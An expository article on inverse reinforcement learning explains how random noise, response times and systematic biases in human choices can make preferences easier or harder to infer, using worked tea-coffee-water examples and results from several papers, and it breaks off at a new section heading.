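# How systematic human suboptimality can make preference inference easier

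## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what perfect choices conceal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that works out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, written as numbers that score each outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score, whereas IRL infers the numbers from the behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, describe it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify them by hand. Specifying them by hand is difficult. In driving, the example used in The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, a programmer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

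Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal control system could recover the costs it minimises. In the 1970s, economists took up similar questions as a way to determine utility from observation. Stuart Russell defined the problem for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for solving it. They also described how many different preferences can explain the same optimal behaviour, which is the difficulty most of this section discusses.

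### From behaviour back to preferences

The demonstrator is the person (in experiments, often a simulated one) whose behaviour provides the evidence. The observer is the program or researcher drawing conclusions from it. The observer tries to infer the demonstrator's reward function, which gives a number for how good each outcome or step is for the demonstrator. The observer sees either the demonstrator's policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or only a sample of actions from it.

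Most of the theory places the demonstrator in a Markov decision process (MDP), a simple model of sequential decisions. At each step the demonstrator is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the present state and the action. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

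To infer a reward function from a policy, the observer has to assume something about how people turn wants into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The simplest is that people always choose optimally. A more elaborate one might include forgetfulness or impatience.

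With a behavioural model in hand, the observer can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the observer found each reward function before seeing any behaviour. The behavioural model supplies the middle term, which is how likely the observed actions would be if a given reward function were the true one. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate reward function and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives their new beliefs. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach because they thought the available information is typically too limited to identify a single reward function. In their example, which has four states, the demonstrator keeps returning to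 one state and from there moves at random among three states. A high reward in any one of those three would explain the behaviour. They also assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward, is not exploring, and follows a fixed policy, which excludes anyone who is still learning.

### Tea, coffee and water

Suppose a person values tea at 3, coffee at 2 and water at 0. The office kitchen offers all three every morning, and the person always takes tea. An automated assistant watches these choices and correctly assumes that the person chooses perfectly.

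Suppose the assistant starts with four candidate reward functions, written in the order tea, coffee, water: (3, 2, 0), (3, 0, 2), (3, 2.9, 0) and (2, 3, 0), each with a prior probability of one quarter. The first cup of tea rules out (2, 3, 0), since someone with those values would have chosen coffee. Under each of the other three, the person is certain to choose tea, so Bayes' rule gives each a probability of one third. Seeing the person choose tea another 499 times would not change these probabilities.

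When the tea runs out, the assistant should pour coffee under (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2.9, 0), and water under (3, 0, 2). A year of flawless data does not help it choose between coffee and water, so it must rely on its prior.

The assistant could learn the person's favourite drink, their full ranking of the drinks (ordinal information), or how strongly they prefer one drink to another (cardinal information). A perfect chooser facing one fixed menu reveals only the favourite.

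The ranking matters when the favourite is unavailable, and the distances between values matter when some options take effort to get. Suppose the tea is on another floor, and the walk takes 0.5 off its value to the person. With values of (3, 2, 0), the trip is worth making, since 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 is more than the coffee's 2. With values of (3, 2.9, 0), it is not, since the coffee's 2.9 is more than 2.5. Both people rank the drinks identically, so an assistant that knew the whole ranking but not the distances would not know whether to go upstairs.

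An observer who only wants to copy the demonstrator in the same kitchen doesn't need to know which of the surviving candidates is right, because all of them lead it to pick tea. The difference matters when the observer has to predict or help under new conditions. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policies around them change, so a model fitted to old decisions fails when a government changes policy. Predicting what people will do in a changed environment requires knowing the specific rewards they face, not just a pattern of rewards that fits their past behaviour.

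### How wide the ambiguity is

The kitchen is a toy, but the same thing happens in any MDP. For the case where rewards depend only on the state, Ng and Russell wrote down the exact condition for a policy to be optimal. If the policy takes action a₁ in every state, then for every other action a the list of rewards R must satisfy

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the chances of moving between states under each action, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R works out how much discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from each state onward. So the condition amounts to this: from every state, a₁ must lead on average to a next state at least as valuable as the one any alternative leads to. These are inequalities, and a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. One member of the region is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Someone who cares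 about nothing has no way to choose badly, so total indifference is consistent with any behaviour at all.

To choose a single reward function from the region, Ng and Russell proposed two rules of thumb. One favours rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best by as wide a margin as possible. The other favours small rewards, with most states at zero. These are reasonable tie-breakers, but they add no evidence. In the kitchen example, with values confined between 0 and 3, they would push the assistant towards (3, 0, 0), and it would conclude that the person does not care whether they get coffee or water. Ramachandran and Amir showed that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, so the tie is broken by that prior's expectation that most rewards are close to zero.

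Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for a more general kind of reward. An observer who knows the optimal policy perfectly, including ties, can assign any value to each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and lower the rewards of all other actions by any amounts. Every reward function built this way has the same optimal policies as the true one. In the kitchen, tea can therefore have any value, and the other two drinks can have any lower values.

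An observer can still, in principle, infer a perfect chooser's preferences. Half of the problem is that the options are fixed. Russell's 1998 definition, as Ramachandran and Amir quote it, asked for measurements of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", and variety does help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest route. Watching the agent for longer in the same maze cannot distinguish these explanations, but moving the walls can. If the agent heads for y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that y has value and roughly how much compared with x.

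Amin and Singh also tested how accurately an observer can infer rewards from a single maze. They simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes with a range of settings for Ng and Russell's method, and even the best combination misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average. An observer who can redesign the world at will does far better, and the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh call that degree of control unrealistic, and most observers of human behaviour cannot choose the options people face.

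### Differences that do no harm

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of notation. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, because the second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. Theorists therefore rarely ask whether an observer can recover the reward function exactly. They call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it except for a stated set of differences, and they study which differences remain.

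One of these recurs throughout the literature. Potential shaping moves reward between time steps without changing which policies are better. Formally, it picks a number Φ(s) for each state s, with Φ = 0 wherever the process ends, and replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a two-step version of the kitchen, for example, the person first walks from the hall to the counter, for a reward of 0. They then take tea, coffee or water, worth 3, 2 and 0 respectively, and the process ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 2 at the counter and 0 in the hall. The reward for the walk becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and the reward for each drink falls by 2, to 1 for tea, 0 for coffee and −2 for water.

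| Plan | Original total | Total after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, then tea | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7 |
| Walk, then coffee | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Walk, then water | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0 |

The totals match, so no sequence of choices could distinguish the two. Yet someone reading the second reward function might conclude that the person enjoys walking to the counter and finds water unpleasant. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this kind of shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment. An observer who recovers a reward function up to potential shaping has therefore recovered nearly everything that affects decisions.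 The observer in the one-menu kitchen is much worse off, because the candidate reward functions there imply different next actions.

### Noise and bias

So far the demonstrator has chosen perfectly. Real people are suboptimal, meaning that they earn less reward under their own reward function than the best available policy would. They can fall short in two different ways.

Noise is random variation in choice. For example, a tea drinker who is half asleep might take coffee on some mornings for no particular reason. Bias is a systematic and predictable departure from the best choice. If the tea takes four minutes to brew and the coffee is ready at once, a person who counts only the next minute will take coffee every morning, even though by their own values the tea is worth the wait.

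Noise and bias cause different problems for an observer who wrongly assumes perfect choice. Noise mostly produces behaviour the observer cannot explain, though over enough mornings tea is still the most frequent choice. Bias produces behaviour that looks entirely consistent but suggests the wrong favourite. More data will not correct this error, and if the observer allows for a little noise, more data will only make it surer that the favourite is coffee.

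The usual model of noise is Boltzmann-rational choice, also called noisily rational choice. Under this model the probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of the action: the reward it brings now plus the discounted rewards to come if the person chooses optimally afterwards. For a single drink, Q is just the value of the drink. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices favour the better actions. With values of (3, 2, 0) and β = 1, the person takes tea about 71% of the time, coffee 26% and water a little under 4%. At β = 0 each drink has a one-in-three chance. At β = 10 the person takes coffee about once in 22,000 mornings, and as β goes to infinity the choices become perfect.

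Under this model, people often make mistakes between options of similar value and rarely between options of very different value, so their error rate indicates how much more they value one option than another, which perfect choices would not reveal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the most popular model of random choice in reward inference and count it as one form of irrationality alongside short-sightedness, over-optimism and several others. It is useful to treat it separately, though, because noise scatters choices around what the person wants, while a bias shifts them in one direction.

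### Measuring what an observer learns

Chan and colleagues use two related quantities to compare how informative different kinds of behaviour are. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward function. It is 0 when the observer is certain and right, and it rises as that probability falls. Mutual information is how much seeing the behaviour reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward function, averaged over the reward functions that might be true.

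In the kitchen with four equally likely candidates, an assistant that has seen no choice has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. A perfect chooser takes tea under three of the candidates, so seeing tea leaves the assistant with a log loss of ln 3, or 1.099. Only the fourth candidate leads to coffee, so seeing coffee identifies it and reduces the log loss to 0. The average log loss after seeing the choice is 0.824, so the mutual information is 1.386 − 0.824 = 0.562. If the assistant had known from the start that tea was the favourite, the mutual information would have been zero, because the three remaining candidates all predict the same choice.

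Mutual information limits how much any method can lower the average log loss, and it assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator behaves. If the observer's behavioural model is wrong, observing the demonstrator can raise the log loss. For example, the impatient person values the drinks at (3, 2, 0) but takes the coffee that is ready. An assistant that assumes perfect choice infers (2, 3, 0) and assigns the true values a probability of zero. Its log loss is infinite, compared with 1.386 for an assistant that observed nothing.

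### Where researchers disagree

Chan and colleagues argue that an observer with the right model of a bias can often infer more about preferences from a biased demonstrator than from a perfect one. The objection is that nobody has the right model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild mismatch between the model and the real behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. Chan and colleagues accept much of this, having found cases where a wrong model left the observer worse off than with its prior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that the observer cannot solve this by learning the bias from behaviour alone, because even a preference for simple explanations would not let it separate what people want from how they go wrong in pursuing it. Others, including Shah and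 colleagues in 2019, have tried to learn preferences and biases together by adding assumptions, for instance that the demonstrator has the same bias across many tasks.

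## The view that random errors reveal how much options differ

If people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, an observer can use the frequency of their mistakes to measure how much the options differ in value. The Boltzmann model gives an exact formula for this relationship.

In the kitchen, with values of (3, 2, 0) and β = 1, the frequencies were about 70.5% tea, 25.9% coffee and 3.5% water. To work back to the values, the observer divides one frequency by another. The sum at the bottom of the Boltzmann formula is the same for every drink, so it cancels:

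P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(3β) / exp(2β) = exp(β × (3 − 2))

The logarithm of this ratio is β times the gap in value. Here ln(70.5 / 25.9) is 1 and ln(70.5 / 3.5) is 3. An assistant that knows β is 1 can therefore conclude that coffee is worth 1 less than tea and that water is worth 3 less than tea.

That is enough to decide whether to go upstairs for tea, unlike a year of perfect choices. With the troublesome rival values, (3, 2.9, 0), and β = 1, a person would take coffee on 46% of mornings instead of 26%. After 100 mornings, the evidence will typically favour the true values over the rival by about 6,000 to 1. The errors that provide this information also lower the average value of the person's drinks to about 2.64, compared with 3 for a perfect chooser.

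### The unit of value stays unknown

The choice frequencies depend on β multiplied by the reward, so they can't determine either one separately. A person with values of (6, 4, 0) and β = 0.5 takes each drink as often as a person with values of (3, 2, 0) and β = 1, since 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 0.5 × 4 = 2. Adding the same amount to all three values also leaves the frequencies unchanged.

The ratios between gaps are still the same whether the person's values for tea, coffee and water are (3, 2, 0) or (6, 4, 0). Coffee is two-thirds of the way from water to tea in both cases, and many decisions depend only on such ratios. Suppose a faulty machine dispenses tea with probability p and water otherwise. Under either set of values, the person should prefer the machine to a guaranteed cup of coffee when p is above 2/3.

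Choice frequencies alone cannot be used to compare how strongly different people want something, so an assistant with one tea bag left could not tell from them which of two colleagues would miss it more. The colleagues might have identical frequencies because they care equally and choose equally carefully, or because one cares twice as much and chooses half as carefully.

An observer who knows β from another source can infer even the absolute scale of the rewards. Chan and colleagues describe a small grid world with two goals, worth either 1 each or 4 each. A perfect chooser behaves the same way in both cases, whereas a Boltzmann-rational one comes closer to perfect behaviour when the goals are worth more.

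### How much noise is useful

This assumes that the observer knows the frequencies, but in practice they have to estimate them. At β = 10, the person takes coffee one morning in 22,000, so the observer would wait about 60 years to see a single mistake. At β = 0.01, the person takes tea 33.8% of the time, coffee 33.4% and water 32.8%, so the observer would need a very large sample to show that these frequencies differ.

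For the cases in between, suppose that only tea and coffee are on offer, their values differ by 1, and the observer knows β. After n choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 / (β√(np(1 − p))), where p is the share of choices that go to tea. The table gives the number of choices needed to reduce this error to 0.1.

| β | Share of tea | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,000 |
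| 1 | 73.1% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The best value of β here is about 2.4, at which the person picks coffee one time in twelve, but it is smaller when the options differ more. For tea and water, which differ by 3, it is 0.8, so no single amount of noise is best for every pair. Someone careful enough to reveal the difference between two similar teas will almost never make the mistakes that would show how much they dislike water.

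### The formal results

Chan and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives an extreme example of random errors making preferences easier to infer. A person in a single state chooses between an action worth θ, a whole number from 1 up to some maximum, and an action worth 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so their policy carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)). This probability is different for every θ, so anyone who knows it can work out θ exactly. The mutual information between the policy and θ therefore reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible values of θ, and that number can be arbitrarily large.

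The proposition is about the policy's exact probabilities, which no observer ever sees. Suppose that θ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100 and that β = 1. Knowing the policy gives ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of information about θ, while watching a single choice gives less than 0.02 on average. To distinguish θ = 10 from θ = 11, the observer has to tell an error rate of one in 22,000 from one in 60,000, so learning θ from choices could take more time than any observer has.

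Chan and colleagues construct a case that shows how much knowing θ matters once the environment changes. At first, one action always wins a prize worth θ, and a perfect chooser always takes it. Then the rules change so that this action brings nothing, while the other wins the prize with probability 2/7 and otherwise loses 1. The other action is now worth (2θ − 5)/7 on average, so it is the better choice if θ is at least 3 and the worse one if θ is 2 or less. Changing the probability of winning moves this threshold, so the observer needs to know θ exactly to act well after every possible change of this kind. The observer can learn θ exactly only from the noisy demonstrator's policy.

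For decision problems with many states, the corresponding result concerns how a reward function ranks policies. Skalse and Abate set out when two reward functions produce the same ranking. The functions can differ by potential shaping, by positive rescaling, or by S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. (If a button gives strong or weak tea with equal probability, values of 4 and 2 lead to the same decisions as values of 3 and 3.) Skalse and colleagues had proved in 2022 that, for a given β, Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves only potential shaping and S′-redistribution undetermined. Together, these results mean an observer who knows the full policy and has the right model will recover a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. The same holds under maximum causal entropy, another common model, in which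 the demonstrator gets a bonus for keeping their choices random.

Optimal behaviour only shows which policies come first in this order. Someone who always takes tea might value tea at 3, coffee at 2 and water at 0, in which case always taking coffee (worth 2) beats flipping a coin between tea and water (worth 1.5). If they valued coffee at 1 instead, they would still always take tea, but the coin flip would beat always taking coffee.

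Sometimes the evidence comes from a person comparing two short stretches of behaviour and saying which they prefer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers people who judge each stretch by its total reward. Its Theorem 3.2 shows that, without noise, even unlimited comparisons can fail to identify the right decision. In one of its examples, a safe action brings 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A noiseless judge gives the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing.

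A noisier judge's choices are more informative. At β = 0.1, the judge prefers the win to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71.1% if it is worth 9, and prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73.1% of the time in both cases. The observer only has to check which of these two preferences the judge expresses more consistently. At β = 1, the same check would require distinguishing a mistake rate of one in 60,000 comparisons from one in 8,000.

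The theorem doesn't depend on gambling. In a version without chance events, based on another example from the paper, the agent can either stop at once for a penalty of 10 or finish in two smaller steps. The two steps are better if each carries a penalty of 4, and stopping is better if each carries a penalty of 6. A noiseless judge who sees one step at a time prefers a small step to stopping in both cases, so the judge's choices never reveal which route is better.

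Knox and colleagues prove that even noiseless comparisons identify the set of optimal policies if people instead judge a stretch of behaviour by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Someone who judges this way would prefer the gamble to playing safe whenever it was worth taking, even though it lost.

Even noisy choices can also leave some reward functions indistinguishable. Suppose a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, and people compare stretches of behavior of equal length by their total reward. Rewards of −1 per step and +1 per step then produce identical comparisons, with or without noise, because each adds the same amount to both stretches. But the agent should reach the goal as quickly as possible if the reward is −1 per step and avoid it forever if the reward is +1.

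### If the noise has a different shape

Most of these recoveries assume that mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. Psychologists and economists have long used it under the name Luce–Shepard choice rule. R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the assumption that how often one option is chosen relative to another doesn't depend on what else is available. In the kitchen example, the person chooses tea 2.7 times as often as coffee, whether or not water is available.

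A year earlier, the economist Gérard Debreu had shown in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that an observer can measure distances between values without assuming a particular formula. He assumed, roughly, that a person chooses more reliably the further apart two options are in value. If the person picks tea over milky tea as often as they pick milky tea over coffee, then the value of milky tea is halfway between the other two. With enough options in between, the observer can build a scale of equal steps on which only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The gamble in Knox and colleagues' example works the same way, since the observer only needs to see which of two preferences is more reliable.

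However, real mistakes may not track value even this loosely. Suppose the person always picks their favourite drink, except on one morning in ten, when they are distracted and grab one of the three at random. They take tea 93.3% of the time and coffee and water 3.3% each. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 concludes that coffee and water are equally good, each worth 3.3 less than tea, and a larger sample would make it more confident. With this kind of noise, the frequencies show only which drink is the person's favourite. Random errors can show how much the options differ only if the person takes more care when more is at stake.

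Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a similar point about people who compare answers from language models. Two answers might differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would almost always pick the better answer in both cases, so the Boltzmann model treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum also note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, which is too few to estimate the choice frequency that the model uses to infer how much the answers differ.

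Whitfill and Slocum then asked people how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. They report that the amounts clustered more tightly around the centre, with fewer extreme values, than the Boltzmann model would imply. Rewards learned from these amounts predicted further amounts with 56% less squared error than rewards learned from choices. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, because only the first method was trained on the quantity being predicted.

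One good reply from defenders of noise is that the observer can test the formula. When the person chooses between two drinks at a time, Boltzmann noise requires the logarithms of the frequency ratios to add up. If the logarithm is 1 for tea against coffee and 2 for coffee against water, it must be 3 for tea against water. For the distracted person, all three are 2.9, so the observer would quickly find out that its model was wrong. If the noise followed a bell curve instead, the logarithms might be 1, 2.1 and 3.4, which don't add up either, but the observer would need far more data to notice.

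An observer can make up for the lack of repeated comparisons by pooling different pairs. If the value of a drink depends on its caffeine and sugar, for example, thousands of pairs that each appear once can show how choice frequencies change with each ingredient. Pooling removes the need for repetition, but the observer has to assume which features matter.

The spelling example is harder to answer. An observer who designs the questions could ask people to choose between sound advice with a spelling mistake and dangerous advice without one, and would soon learn which matters more. But most observers take whatever comparisons they get, and when people choose correctly nearly every time, their few mistakes may depend more on how easy a difference is to spot than on how much it matters. The argument that random errors reveal how much options differ is strongest when the options are close enough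 that people fairly often choose the wrong one. For large gaps, the estimated size depends almost entirely on the assumed formula.

### How long people take to choose

Hesitation, like error, is a sign of imperfect deliberation. A perfect chooser would not need to hesitate, but people tend to choose slowly between options they like about equally and quickly when they have a clear favourite. An observer who times a choice can therefore learn something about how strongly the person prefers one option, even when the person chooses correctly.

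The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, which Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply to learning rewards. While a person considers two options, evidence for one over the other builds up as a random walk. The walk drifts at an average speed r, which is the difference in value between the options, and random jolts push it back and forth. The person picks one option when the total reaches a boundary at a, and the other when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher boundary. The model then gives

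P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

mean response time = a × tanh(ar) / r

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as ar grows. The choice probability is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β = 2a. If the observer writes +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the average choice is tanh(ar), and dividing this by the mean response time leaves r / a. With a = 1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly the gap in value.

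| Gap in value | Better option chosen | Mean time (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 0.997 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.332 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.100 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.050 |

When the gap between two options is small, response times hardly change with its size, and choice frequencies provide most of the information. When the gap is large, the frequencies stay near 100%, but the response time still halves when the gap doubles. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a linear reward function from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times removes this exponential growth. For a single pair that the person compares repeatedly, their formulas imply that an observer who sees only the choices needs 1.8 times as many of them as one who also sees response times if the gap is 1, and about 34 times as many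 if it is 3.

Response times also help with the unknown unit of value. Choices depend only on the boundary multiplied by the gap, so a hasty person with a gap of 1 and a boundary of 1 makes the same choices as a careful person with a gap of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. But the careful person takes four times as long. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer can use this difference to recover the gap and the boundary separately. The result relies on the convention that everyone's random jolts are the same size, because doubling a person's gap, boundary and jolt size together would leave both their choices and their response times unchanged.

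Echenique and colleagues are mainly interested in groups of anonymous people who want different things. Suppose that one person values tea 5 above coffee, and three people value coffee 1 above tea. Tea is worth 0.5 more on average, but at β = 1 the four of them choose it only 45% of the time, because the tea lover's probability of choosing tea cannot exceed 100%, however strong the preference. An observer who pools their choices will therefore wrongly conclude that the group values coffee more on average, however much data there is. To avoid this error, Echenique and colleagues first estimate the boundary from the fastest responses, which depend mostly on how far away the boundary is. They then weight each choice by a function of its response time, so that the weighted choices average out to the group's mean gap. This works even if each person chooses only once, but it requires everyone to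 share the same boundary.

A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people, who could have a smaller payment today or $10 after a delay of between a day and a year. The aim was to recover how the average person weighs money against waiting. With 5,000 choices, the new method's estimate reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These similarities correspond to errors of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. The new method did better, but choices alone had already come close to the target. The target came from fitting the Boltzmann model to each person's choices, so the test cannot show whether either method found what people truly wanted.

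Predicting new choices is a cleaner test. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used the same experiment, with 100 people, and fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices. On the remaining 40 or so, the model that used response times was wrong 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the choice-only model, or about one fewer mistake for every two people. Using response times also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of participants, which suggests that choices alone make people look slightly more impatient than they are.

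Response times can help a model predict a new person's choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one item at random from the pair they chose. A model trained on other people saw 16 choices by someone new and had to predict another. It was right 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without. With only 4 choices, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. In simulations, though, response times made predictions worse for people who resembled those in the training data.

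These are modest gains from small laboratory datasets, and the larger experiments used artificial response times. Sawarni and colleagues used around 500,000 images with text prompts, but simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. Real response times also include reading time, which increases with the length of the text, and some people are generally slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore discards the exact times and keeps only their order within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. It assumes only that a faster choice within a group means a stronger preference. In simulations where people had different speeds, it matched choice-only learning with 61% to 83% as much data, and shuffling the times removed this advantage.

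Even that weaker assumption fails in Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling mistake. People can spot a misspelt word at a glance but may have to read two medical answers closely to find the dangerous one. An observer who took faster choices to mean stronger preferences would conclude that the spelling mattered more.

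## The view that known biases reveal more than rational behaviour

A biased person may make the same mistake every time, so an observer can't learn from how often it happens. The mistake can still be informative, though, if someone with different preferences would have made a different one. In a 2021 study of this idea, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated demonstrators with various biases and gave the observer an exact model of each bias. They found that many of the biased demonstrators revealed more about their reward functions than a perfectly rational one did.

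Chan and colleagues' main result is that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, even when the observer perfectly understands how both behave. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns the training of language models on human judgements, cites the study for roughly a weaker and less surprising claim, that an observer watching a biased person does better by modelling the bias than by ignoring it.

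### Biases as changes to one calculation

To put very different biases on the same footing, Chan and colleagues write each one as a change to the Bellman update, the step that planning algorithms use to compute the value V(s) of a state s:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a in state s, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, weights each sum by the probability of reaching s′, and totals the results. The highest total becomes the new V(s). A rational planner starts with every value at zero, repeats this update until the values settle, and then takes the best action in each state. A biased planner does the same calculation with one part changed.

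| Bias | What changes in the update |
|---|---|
| Short horizon | The planner stops after h rounds, so rewards more than h steps away count for nothing |
| Impatience | The discount rate γ is too low |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
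| Loss aversion (prospect theory) | Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and large amounts are compressed |
| Caring only about peaks | The best single moment counts, instead of the total |

The illusion of control replaces each probability P with one proportional to Pⁿ. At n = 1 the person sees the odds correctly. At n = 3, a drinks machine that dispenses tea 60% of the time and water 40% of the time seems to the person to dispense tea 77% of the time. As n grows, the person behaves more and more as if the most likely outcome were certain.

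Optimism distorts probabilities according to how good the outcomes are:

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

A person with ω = 0 is realistic, and one with a negative ω is a pessimist. Suppose the machine dispenses tea, worth 3, or water, worth 0, with equal probability. An optimist with ω = 1 multiplies the weight on tea by e³, or about 20, so they treat tea as 95% likely.

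In its purest form, the bias of caring only about peaks replaces the sum inside the brackets, R + γV(s′), with the larger of R and V(s′). A person with this bias prefers one excellent cup of tea to any number of good ones.

### The simulated demonstrators

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems with 10 states each. The observer had 64 candidate reward functions and saw a demonstrator take 3, 15 or 30 steps. The problems were small enough for the observer to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so the results reflect how informative the behaviour was, not errors from an approximate algorithm. If the 64 candidates start out equally likely, the observer's log loss before seeing any steps is ln 64, or 4.16.

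Chan and colleagues varied the strength of each bias and measured the observer's log loss. Every bias except the prospect-theory one gave a lower loss than rational behaviour at some strength, and optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the lowest. But too strong a bias raised the loss, and at extreme settings several biased demonstrators were less informative than the rational one.

The results were similar in a 5 × 5 gridworld, which shows more clearly why a bias helps. The demonstrator walks on ice among holes and rewards worth between 0 and 4. Falling into a hole subtracts 10, and one move in five slips sideways. In one case, the observer knows that the farther reward is worth 4 and has to infer whether the nearer one is worth 1 or 0. A rational demonstrator detours around a hole to reach the 4 either way, so their behaviour doesn't reveal whether they value the nearer reward at all. A demonstrator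 who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1, missing the larger one, but not if it is worth 0. The observer can therefore infer the nearer reward's value from whether they go for it.

Optimism helps in a different way, by removing the caution that can hide which reward a person prefers. Suppose that the rewards are either (4, 1) or (1, 4) and the person is standing next to a hole. A rational person steps away from the hole in both cases, because the harm from a slip would outweigh either reward. An optimist with ω = 3.16 underestimates the danger and heads straight for the larger reward, going up in one case and down in the other.

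### Short-sighted drivers

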